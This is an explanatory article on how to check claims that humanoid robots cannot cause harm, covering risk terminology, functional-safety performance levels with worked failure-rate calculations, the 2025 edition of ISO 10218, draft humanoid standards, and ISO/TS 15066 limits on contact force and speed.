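# Verifying claims that robots and AI systems cannot cause harm

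## What a claim that a robot cannot cause harm asserts

A robot safety claim is a statement by a maker or seller about the injuries that a machine can cause. Factories have usually kept robots and workers apart. When a robot is behind a fence, such a claim is easy to understand because nobody is near it while it moves. The claim is harder to interpret when a company sells a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human body, for work among people. In September 2026 the American manufacturer Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, but the company built Digit 5 to work without them, Claims Journal reported in *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Other vendors make broader claims. Pape (2025) reports in *Chinese company Xpeng brings Asimov robots into mass production* that Xpeng's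 chief executive said the company's Iron humanoid must adhere to Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being.

When a vendor says that a robot "cannot hurt anyone", a buyer or regulator has to find out what the vendor means before checking whether it is true. Read literally, the claim is that harm is impossible, which is stronger than saying that harm is rare. But vendors use the same words for a physical limit, a failure statistic, a theorem, a clean test record or a training method, and each of these fails in a different way.

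The example here is an imaginary two-legged humanoid that carries 11 kg boxes from a press to a conveyor belt while workers walk past. It weighs about 65 kg, roughly the same as earlier versions of Agility's Digit. Real humanoids vary widely in weight. The home robot NEO weighs 30 kg (1X's product page, *NEO*), Atlas weighs 90 kg (Boston Dynamics, *Atlas spec sheet*, 2026), and Digit 5 weighs 129 kg (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人*, 2026).

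### The basic terms

The machinery standard ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, as quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022). ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, also includes damage to property or the environment. If the example robot drops a box on a worker's foot, the injury is harm under both definitions, but if the box lands on empty floor, damage to its contents is harm only under the wider one.

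A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the robot's swinging arm or its 65 kg body balanced on two feet. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same fall carries more risk beside a packing bench where six people stand than in an aisle that one person crosses twice a day. Residual risk is what remains after all protective measures are in place. For example, a robot that reliably stops for people can still trip over a strap while someone is passing. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe robot can still carry some risk. They advise against using the word "safe" where it adds no information, because readers tend to take it as a promise that no risk exists.

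The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as a function whose failure could increase a risk. On the example robot, stopping when a person comes within two metres is a safety function, but placing the box squarely on the belt probably is not.

When something goes wrong, a safety function brings the machine to a safe state. For an arm bolted to the floor, this is usually standstill with the power off, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early safety controller, located outside the robot, that created a new risk because the robot fell if the controller lost communication with it. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Digit later received a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without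 falling. A plausible safe state for the example robot is therefore sitting or crouching with the power off, though the robot remains a hazard until it reaches that position.

A learned policy is a neural network, trained on data, that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. The example robot's policy receives camera images and the instruction "put the box on the belt" and produces motions of the arms and legs. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which process images and language and generate movements in a single network. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that their errors, unlike harmful text, act directly on the physical world and may be irreversible. Such a network contains no written rule against hitting people that an engineer could find and check.

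Operating conditions are the places, people, tasks and circumstances that a safety claim covers. For the example robot, they might be a dry, level floor, trained adult workers and boxes of no more than 11 kg. The draft revision of ISO 12100 by the standards body ISO divides a machine's limits into limits of use, space and time, among others.

### Five claims in the same words

Taken literally, "cannot" means that the machine lacks the energy or the reach to do the damage. 1X makes a narrow claim of this type about its robot NEO, saying that covers over the joints make its surface "entirely pinch proof". An inspector can test that with a finger-sized probe, and one gap that traps the probe refutes it. According to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*, the company has also made the much wider claim that gentle movements make NEO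 safe around people. The absence of pinch points cannot support this wider claim. 1X also lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second and a carrying capacity of 25 kg, so a blow or a dropped load needs separate evidence.

Claims about a robot's energy often fail because they omit a source of energy. Suppose the vendor of the 65 kg humanoid limits it to a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is then 0.5 × 65 × 1.4², or about 64 joules. If the robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, gravity releases 65 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 510 joules, eight times as much. Not all of that energy would go into a person underneath, but no limit on the motors removes it. Showing one physically possible route to the injury is enough to refute the claim, even if no one has yet suffered that injury.

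The vendor may instead mean that a protective device prevents the harm. Digit 5, for example, detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary. Such devices can fail, so they can at best make harm rare, and an accurate claim includes a failure rate. Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. Suppose the example robot's stop function fails dangerously once in ten million operating hours on average, and a customer runs 500 robots for 4,000 hours a year each. The fleet runs two million hours a year, so the customer should expect 0.2 dangerous failures a year, or one every five years. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at that moment.

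A single failure does not refute a stated failure rate. If the rate is right and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the first year is about 18%. The chance of three or more is about 0.1%, so three failures would be strong evidence that the rate is wrong. A buyer can also challenge the calculation before any failure occurs by finding a case it omits. For example, a person detector whose electronics never break may still miss a worker kneeling behind a pallet.

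Researchers sometimes offer a third kind of support, a proof in a mathematical model. *VLPSA* (2026) presents a safety filter, software that checks the movements a learned policy proposes and changes those that would break a limit. It gives conditions under which the robot's whole body and any object in its grip are guaranteed to avoid collisions. A proof about the example robot might assume that the sensors report the position of every person and that the feet do not slip. An error in the reasoning would invalidate the proof, but even with a valid proof, the robot could cause harm if oil on the floor made its feet slip.

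Cryptographers have faced the same problem. DFC, a candidate for the American encryption standard in the late 1990s, came with "provable" security against some forms of attack. *Status Report on the First Round* describes how other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher using methods outside the proof's model. The cipher's designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added protection. Similarly, a proof about a robot can rule out a whole class of accidents, which no amount of testing can do, but it doesn't cover accidents that its model cannot represent.

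Sometimes the vendor means only that the harm has not happened in tests. That may be true, and a later injury would not make it false, but the injury would show that "cannot" did not follow from "has not". Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that a polished demonstration shows what a robot does under ideal conditions and nothing about the rare, messy situations that decide whether it is safe. A long record is better evidence than a demonstration if it comes from the right conditions. Agility had logged more than 65,000 operating hours when it launched Digit 5, but it had kept its deployed robots behind barriers. Those hours can be informative about falls and breakdowns, but they provide very little evidence about how often a Digit would strike a worker standing next to it.

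The claim that a robot cannot cause harm is weakest when it rests on the developer having trained or instructed the model not to. Xpeng's appeal to Asimov's laws seems to rest on this basis, since the laws have to be implemented somehow and the announcement names no physical limit or protective device. Training changes what a policy tends to do but does not rule out any movement the motors can make. According to *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), policies that learn by imitating demonstrations also have no representation of what an action will lead to and no mechanism for declining to act.

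Instructing a robot to act safely does not reliably make it do so. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four learned policies on handling objects and checked for safety before, during and after each movement. Of the runs in which the robot completed its task, 70.84% were unsafe. With a safety instruction added to the prompt, 69.98% were. "Unsafe" here includes leaving an object in an unstable position, so these are not injury rates, and the experiment tested instructions rather than safety training. But it shows that a robot can complete its task unsafely even when instructed to be safe. The claim that the example robot cannot cause harm would be false if it swung a box into a colleague even once, however carefully the developer chose the training data.

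### Why "cannot" needs conditions

A categorical claim that a robot cannot cause a given harm means that the robot does not cause it in any situation the operating conditions allow. A single counterexample disproves the claim, and a million uneventful hours do not prove it unless they cover every such situation. The claim that the harm is rare instead puts an upper limit on its probability, so it can still be true after an accident.

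Until the vendor specifies C and H, nobody can say what would count as a counterexample. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a claim as a statement whose truth can be evaluated and that is supported by arguments from evidence. Those arguments may have their own conditions and assumptions. "Our robot cannot hurt anyone" does not meet that description. Agility began its safety work by asking "safe for what? For where? And for whom?", and a buyer also needs to ask about misuse.

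The claim first needs to specify the harm, because evidence that a robot won't crush fingers doesn't show that it won't cause a concussion. It needs to specify the people, because a child's head is at the height of an adult's hip, and a worker who knows the robot's route behaves differently from a visitor. It needs to specify the place, because a ramp or a wet floor changes the chance of a fall. It also needs to specify which misuse it covers. ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and of elderly or disabled people. A worker in a hurry will at some point reach into the box while the robot is still walking, so a claim that excludes this doesn't cover normal working conditions.

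Vendors can also abuse conditions. The claim that a robot "cannot injure anyone when used correctly" becomes irrefutable if the vendor may classify every injury afterwards as incorrect use, so the vendor should specify the conditions in advance. A usable claim about the example robot might be that, on a dry, level floor and with a box of at most 11 kg, its elbow joint cannot crush an adult worker's finger, even if the worker grabs the arm while it moves. This narrow claim could well be true in the full sense of "cannot" if the joint has no gap that a finger fits into. Categorical claims can be reasonable, but they become hard to defend as the list of harms grows, particularly for a machine with hands. The example robot has no blade, but it is physically able to pick up a box cutter that someone left on the belt.

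### Eliminate, protect, inform

Engineers and lawmakers prescribe the same order of steps for reducing risk. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, the manufacturer must first eliminate hazards by design or, where that is not possible, minimise the risks. Next it must take protective measures against the risks that it cannot eliminate. Finally it must inform users of the remaining risks and say whether they need training or protective equipment. ISO/IEC give the same sequence as inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They use this order because measures built into the product are likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions.

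For the example robot, elimination could mean covering the joints so that fingers cannot get in, or replacing the legs with a wide wheeled base that does not need to balance. Legged humanoids are a bigger safety risk near people than comparable machines on wheels, according to Claims Journal. If the job requires legs, the robot can still fall, so the manufacturer moves on to protection, such as a barrier around the work area or a function that makes the robot sit down when someone approaches. The manufacturer then tells workers about the remaining risk. It might warn them that the robot can still fall while it is sitting down and that they should keep two metres away.

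The third step would be unnecessary if the first two always succeeded. The regulation sets the elimination of any risk as the aim of protective measures, but it allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting its objectives. The design must then approach those objectives as far as possible. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards and therefore some residual risk. A vendor is inconsistent if it advertises that the whole machine cannot hurt anyone but tells workers in the manual to keep their distance. Of the three steps, only elimination can make "cannot" literally true, and only for the hazard that the designer has removed.

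## How functional-safety standards rate protective functions

The example robot needs a sensor, a computer and motors or brakes to stop when a person comes within two metres, and any of these can fail. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such control systems and protective devices working correctly.

Engineers rate protective functions with two families of standards. ISO 13849-1, which covers the control systems of machines, grades each safety function from performance level (PL) a to PL e, with e the strictest. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. IEC 62061 applies SIL 1 to 3 to machinery.

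Both scales rate a protective function, such as stopping the robot, by the average probability per hour that the function fails dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the function no longer protects people, as when a scanner stops detecting them. A scanner that halts the robot for no reason has not failed dangerously. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, shows how the two scales correspond. The last column of the table gives the expected number of dangerous failures per year in a fleet of 1,000 robots, each with one such function and running 4,000 hours a year.

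| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 12 to 40 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 4 to 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.04 to 0.4 |

The guide explains the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The current edition, from 2023, keeps the five levels but calls the quantity an average frequency, according to a comparison of terms by IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software.

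### From a failure rate to an injury

The fleet in the table runs four million hours a year. If its stop function fails dangerously once per million hours, the upper limit for PL d, the operator should expect four such failures a year. The chance of a year without any is about 2%. A single robot would fail this way only once in 250 years on average, so someone who owned just one would probably never see it happen.

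Fleets of this size are realistic. The 2025 market for full-size humanoids was about 7,000 units, according to the International Federation of Robotics press release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). If all of them ran 4,000 hours a year, each with one protective function at the highest dangerous-failure rate PL d allows, they would have about 28 dangerous failures a year.

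The failure rate applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake. In a simple chain, the failure of any part disables the protective function, so engineers add the parts' failure rates. Suppose a scanner, a safety computer and a motor drive each fail dangerously 0.4 times per million hours. Each part is within PL d, but together they fail dangerously 1.2 times per million hours, which is PL c. A stop function can therefore fall short of PL d even if its scanner is certified to PL d.

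A dangerous failure can cause injury only when someone needs the function. Suppose a worker comes within reach of each example robot once an hour, and a robot that failed to stop would hit the worker one time in a hundred. Staff test the stop function at the start of every eight-hour shift, so a failure lasts four hours on average before they find it. Four failures a year then lead to 16 unprotected encounters and about 0.16 collisions, or one collision every six years. If staff test only once a month, the same failure rate leads to an average of nearly three collisions a year, even if the first collision after each failure reveals the fault. Whether a collision causes an injury depends on the force and the part of the body hit.

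The calculation can also leave out dangerous failures when the robot has two legs. Hauke and colleagues assume, as a general approximation, that half of all component failures are dangerous, because the others leave the machine in a safe state or only make it less productive. The example humanoid falls over without power, so some failures that are safe on a fixed arm are dangerous on this robot.

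Machines that hold up heavy loads have a similar problem, since the load may drop when the power fails. The 2015 edition suggests separate safety functions for the cases with and without power, and the calculated rate does not include failures of the mains supply. A humanoid vendor should likewise be able to explain what the robot does when its battery cuts out, since the PL of the stop function may not cover that case.

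### Choosing the required level

Before designing a safety function, engineers decide how reliable it has to be. ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree with three questions: whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long periods, and whether they could still avoid the accident, perhaps because the machine moves slowly. The most favourable answers lead to performance level (PL) a and the least favourable to PL e.

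Workers often pass the example robot, and if it fell on one of them, the injury could be irreversible. The tree then gives PL d if the designer thinks that workers can get out of the way, and PL e if not. A fall takes about a second, so it is hard to justify assuming that they can. PL d also permits ten times the failure rate of PL e. Because the required level depends partly on judgement, a buyer should ask to see the designer's answers as well as the result.

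### Redundancy, self-tests and common causes

To calculate the level that a design achieves, engineers start with the mean time to dangerous failure of its parts. This is an average over many parts, and any one of them may fail sooner. ISO 13849-1 assumes a constant failure rate over a service life of 20 years. If the mean time is 100 years, about 18% of the parts will fail dangerously in that service life. A hundred years is 876,000 hours, so the rate for each part is about 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours.

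The standard sorts designs into five categories by how they withstand faults. In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the safety function. Category B can reach at most PL b. Category 1 requires parts with a good record in safety applications, or parts that designers have shown to be suitable by established principles. It can reach PL c but no higher because, outside category 4, designers may not count a mean time to failure above 100 years for any channel (a chain of parts that can carry out the function). A single untested channel is therefore rated at 1.14 or more failures per million hours, just too many for PL d. Category 1 is also of little use for a robot's safety computer, because microprocessors do not generally qualify as the well-tried parts it requires.

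Category 2 adds automatic tests and can reach PL d. The tests have to find a fault before someone needs the function, so as a rule they run at least 100 times as often as the function is needed. If a worker approaches the example robot every ten minutes, the robot has to test its stop function at least every six seconds. It can instead run the test when the worker approaches, if it can still reach a safe state in time.

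In categories 3 and 4, no single fault may disable the function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, either of which can stop the robot. Each channel might have its own sensor and computer. Both categories can reach PL e, but category 4 has stricter requirements for parts and tests, and the function must also keep working if undetected faults accumulate.

The benefit of a second channel depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. ISO 13849-1 classes coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Suppose both channels have a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years. When a test detects a fault in one channel, it brings the robot to a safe state. The function is lost only if one channel fails undetected and the other then fails too. Averaged over the service life, this happens at a rate of roughly

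(1 − DC) × λ² × T,

where DC is the diagnostic coverage, λ is the failure rate of one channel and T is 20 years in hours. With 60% coverage, the result is 0.4 × (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × 175,200, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With 90% coverage it is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

This formula assumes that the channels fail independently, but heat, dirt or a voltage spike can disable both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and often estimate its rate as a fraction β (beta) of one channel's failure rate. A β of 2% adds about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, bringing the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ with 60% coverage (just within PL d) and 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ with 90% coverage (PL e).

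If β is 10%, common causes alone contribute about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, so no amount of self-testing can bring this design back to PL e. With good tests, two channels would still fail only about a tenth as often as one, so Hauke and colleagues seem to overstate the effect for this design when they write that a β of 10% or more almost completely wipes out the benefit of redundancy.

Designers rarely know β precisely, so ISO 13849-1 gives them a checklist of eight precautions worth 100 points in total, such as protection against overloads and electromagnetic interference. A design in category 2, 3 or 4 needs 65 points, and the standard's simplified calculation assumes a β of 2% for designs that pass. Separating the signal paths earns 15 points, and using different technologies or designs in the two channels earns 20. A design that does neither can still pass with exactly 65 points if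 it includes all the other precautions, so the channels in a dual-channel design can be identical.

Designers may also exclude a fault from the calculation if it is technically very improbable. For example, they may assume that the tracks on a properly designed circuit board will not peel off. They have to document their reasons unless these are obvious. A buyer should ask for the list of exclusions along with the failure rate, since the rate does not include excluded faults.

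### Design errors

The calculated rate covers random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks or a transistor that burns out, but not systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, design, software, installation or maintenance. Suppose an engineer enters a detection distance of 0.2 metres instead of 2 metres, and both channels use that value. Every part works and the calculation still gives PL d, but none of the 1,000 robots stops in time. Random faults would have disabled the function about four times a year across all 1,000 robots.

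Redundancy does not help if both channels contain the same mistake. Even channels of different design can fail together. Hauke and colleagues give the example of an overvoltage in the power supply that disables two standard industrial controllers at the same time. They warn that even the best failure probabilities do not help if the designers overlook something fundamental, such as the environment in which the customer will use the product.

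ISO 13849-1 requires precautions against systematic failures, including function tests, documentation and rules for developing software. Some of these become stricter as the required level rises. But the assessment is qualitative, so a vendor's stated failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour does not include the chance that somebody wrote the wrong specification.

Experts have disagreed about whether such precautions are enough for complex software. The United Kingdom voted against adopting the 2006 edition as a European standard. In the foreword to the British version, the standards body BSI said the UK committee feared the document might lead to complex programmable systems with "inappropriate safety performance". The standard has since changed, although experts working on the 2015 edition still thought its software requirements needed a thorough revision. The British concern seems more relevant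 to a humanoid than to the paper-cutting guillotine that Hauke and colleagues use as their main example. The guillotine has to stop a blade moving along a fixed path, but a humanoid has to stop safely from almost any posture, possibly while holding a box. Person detectors based on machine learning add further difficulties, because nobody writes their decision rules down.

### The 2025 standard for industrial robots

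Standards for particular types of machine can specify which safety functions are necessary and how reliable they should be. The standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and ISO published a new edition in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for system integrators, the companies that turn a robot into a working installation (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025).

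Part 2 treats the robot's tool, its task program, its intended use and the workpiece together as a "robot application". This matters because a manufacturer may not know whether a customer will fit a soft gripper or a blade. Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that Part 2 also applies to companies that buy the equipment and assemble it themselves. She leads the expert group responsible for the standard and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots.

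The previous edition, from 2011, generally required PL d and category 3 for safety-related control functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes how the new edition largely abandons this blanket rule. An annex to Part 2 lists almost all conceivable safety functions and gives each a default level:

- The emergency stop, which ends all hazardous machine functions, has a default of PL c or SIL 1.
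- The protective stop, which ends the hazardous functions that a protective device such as a scanner controls, has a default of PL d or SIL 2.
- Reduced speed, which limits the robot to at most 250 millimetres per second, also has a default of PL d or SIL 2.

All three functions are mandatory. The emergency stop has the lowest level, probably because people press it only when something else has already gone wrong, whereas workers may depend on the protective stop many times in a shift.

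The choice between PL and SIL can matter too. SIL 1 allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours, but PL c allows only three. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, emergency stops that barely meet SIL 1 would fail dangerously about 40 times a year in total, compared with about 12 for stops that barely meet PL c.

Designers can depart from a default level if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. This is reasonable, because a slow robot in a room that people seldom enter may need less protection than a fast one beside a walkway. But it means that conformity with ISO 10218-2 does not guarantee that the protective stop reaches PL d. The vendor has to state the level and, if it is below the default, provide the assessment that justifies it.

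The new edition also divides industrial robots into two classes. Class 1 covers very weak robots reasonably judged not to pose a significant hazard, and their control functions usually need only PL b. Class 2 covers all other industrial robots, probably the vast majority. A low performance level on a Class 1 robot does not necessarily indicate poor design, because a failed stop function matters less if the robot is too weak to hurt anyone. However, the class describes the robot without its tool, and a sharp tool could make even a weak robot dangerous.

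Buyers should check which edition of ISO 10218 a vendor means, because the 2011 version of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 version requires more than 20. According to Nelson Shea, every robot manufacturer fell short of the new edition when it appeared, and ISO will probably withdraw the old one in spring 2027. The new edition also includes limits for contact between robots and people, and it has been a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive since September 2026.

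### Which standard covers which robot

The default levels in ISO 10218 do not specify how reliable a robot's balance has to be. In 2025 MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, invited comments on a proposal for a new standard to fill this gap. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial environments.

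| Standard | Robots covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal or commercial use, excluding industrial and medical applications | 2014 edition published; revision at final-draft stage |
| ISO 25785-1 | Dynamically stable industrial robots, which need active control to stay upright | Committee draft |

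The last of these would cover the example robot. ISO's catalogue lists *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft under consultation. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. If the group keeps to that timeline, the standard would be published in mid-2028. The draft still has to go through a wider ISO comment and voting stage and final approval, so its requirements can change. A separate Part 2 will cover integrating such robots into workplaces.

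The revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is closer to publication. It is a final draft in the approval phase and will replace the 2014 edition. The testing company Intertek already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar advertisement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. But ISO's catalogue still lists the revision as under development, so vendors that claim conformity with it should specify which text they used.

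Which standard applies to a robot can depend as much on its workplace as on its body. The draft ISO 25785-1 applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Once published, it would cover a humanoid working in a factory, while the same humanoid carrying luggage in a hotel would come under the service-robot standard. The draft also excludes robots whose travel speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. This exclusion could affect many current humanoids, since their applications often require human teleoperation, according to IFR. The draft does not cover the hazards of work in freezers either, so a cold-store operator would need additional evidence.

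ISO is preparing further safety standards. One working draft covers industrial mobile robots but excludes those that need active balancing. Another, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set out requirements common to service and industrial robots.

Some robot standards do not rate safety functions. In September 2026, Chinese state media announced the first international standard for legged robots (李, 2026, *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*). It provides methods for assessing how well these robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, perceive their surroundings, and make decisions. A robot could do well on these assessments without a rated stop function. A vendor's statement that its humanoid "meets the international standard for legged robots" would therefore be little evidence about the risk of injury.

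In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and gave less attention to standardisation, and that the use of key safety standards in research lagged behind the technology.

Manufacturers can apply ISO 13849-1 to individual functions of a balancing robot, such as sitting down when a person approaches. But no published ISO safety standard for this type of industrial robot specifies which functions it needs and how reliable each should be. Balance itself may be the hardest safety function to rate. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot fell beside workers once every 1,000 hours, it would exceed that limit by a factor of a thousand, even if its stop function met PL d.

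### What conformity establishes

A vendor can use these standards to establish that a safety function meets a stated level in a stated use. For the example robot, the vendor might show that the function "sit down when the scanner detects an adult within two metres" reaches PL d on a dry, level floor. This is much better evidence than a promise that the robot will stop, because the vendor has to identify the parts involved, calculate how often they fail and document its precautions against design errors.

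A vendor that describes an entire robot as "PL d" has not made clear which function it rated. The rating of one function also does not show that the robot has all the functions it needs. For example, a PL d protective stop does not protect a worker whose foot is under a box when the gripper opens.

Even a component's rating may depend on how the buyer uses it. A manufacturer can supply a safety scanner with a stated PL on condition that the surrounding system carries out additional tests. If the robot maker leaves those tests out, it cannot rely on the stated PL, even though the scanner's certificate is genuine.

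## Limits on force, speed and distance around people

The strongest basis for claiming that a robot cannot injure someone is that it lacks the energy, because a motor too weak to hurt anyone stays too weak even if a safety function fails or the software misbehaves. For example, a small arm on a bench might have 200 grams of moving parts and a motor that cannot drive them faster than 0.5 metres per second or push with more than 65 newtons. A blow from this arm would carry at most 0.025 joules. That is just within the limit for blunt contact with the face, the region for which robot standards permit the least force.

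Few useful robots are this weak. Most robots that work beside people could exceed the limits, and a control system keeps them within those limits. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, calls for safety functions that monitor force, speed and position, normally at PL d. A claim that such a robot "cannot" exceed the limits is again a claim about how often its safety functions fail, so a buyer should ask whether the motors are too weak to exceed the limits or whether software prevents it.

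### Clamping and impact, force and pressure

The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO published it in 2016 and carried the limits over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The limits apply to power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch people but must not press or strike them too hard.

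ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, or clamping, the robot can trap part of the body, such as a hand between a gripper and a conveyor frame. In transient contact, or free impact, the body can recoil. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one, so the limits for free impact are twice those for clamping, except for the skull, forehead and face, where the limits are the same.

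Every contact has to meet both a force limit and a pressure limit. IBF Solutions explains that pressure, which is force divided by contact area, matters most for edges and corners, while contact with broad or padded surfaces usually reaches the force limit first. Padding can bring the pressure close to zero, but DGUV points out that a soft blow can still overload deeper tissue or knock a worker over.

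Suppose the example robot bumps a worker's breastbone with the corner of its box, over an area of 0.25 square centimetres. The pressure limit there is 120 newtons per square centimetre for clamping and 240 for free impact. If the force is spread evenly over that area, the corner reaches the free-impact limit at 60 newtons. A broad surface could exert 280 newtons before reaching the force limit for the chest.

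### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits are based on measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limit for each place is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. A vendor that meets these limits has therefore not shown that contact with its robot is painless.

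DGUV derived the force limits differently, from a review of 180 publications. It describes them as thresholds for injuries below level 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The doubling for free impact also comes from earlier publications. DGUV considers both sufficiently conservative.

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the existing limits come from a literature survey and that no experiments on people have verified them. This criticism seems too sweeping for the pressure limits, given the Mainz study, but it fits DGUV's own account of the force limits. The same criticism applies to the specification's values for body stiffness, which engineers need to calculate speeds and build test devices.

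The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device and calculated new limits. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that using the old stiffness values to test robots against new limits would give incorrect results and could endanger workers. ISO expected its values to change in later editions, but the 2025 standard kept them.

Pain is used as the criterion because it generally begins before injury, so a limit based on it leaves a margin. Another reason is that there is little data on mild injuries in living people. According to Zanella and colleagues, existing estimates come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

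### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot controls its speed more directly than the force of a collision, so engineers convert one into the other. ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the tissue. When the robot strikes, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The energy in the compressed tissue is then

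½ × μ × v² = F² / 2k,

where v is the robot's speed towards the person before impact, F is the peak force and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The reduced mass μ combines the effective masses of the robot (m_R) and the body part (m_H):

μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Solving for the speed at which the force just reaches its limit gives

v_max = F_max / √(μ × k).

For the chest, the specification sets a clamping limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for free impact. It also gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the same clamping limit, stiffness and mass, and DGUV's tables contain the same force and stiffness.

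The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with 18 kg of moving parts and an 11 kg box has an effective mass of 20 kg. The reduced mass is then 13.3 kg, and the maximum speed is 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, the tissue absorbs 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules.

The next table gives the speeds for the same robot and other parts of the body. The last column is for a body part that cannot move, so the calculation uses the robot's full 20 kg instead of the reduced mass.

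| Body region | Force limit, clamping / free impact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Maximum speed, free impact (m/s) | Maximum speed, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 / 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 / 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Chest | 140 / 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Pelvis | 180 / 360 | 25 | 40 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 / 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.11 |

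DGUV wants the workplace laid out to prevent contact with the head, or to minimize it where it cannot be prevented, so the speeds for the face and skull do not make such contact acceptable. It rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx.

Experts disagree about how to treat a fast blow to a trapped body part. Zanella and colleagues object that the specification lowers the force limit for clamping but still uses a calculation for a body that can recoil. For a hand, that calculation permits a speed of 0.67 metres per second, about six times the 0.11 in the table. In the model, a 20 kg robot striking a trapped hand at that speed would produce a peak force of about 820 newtons.

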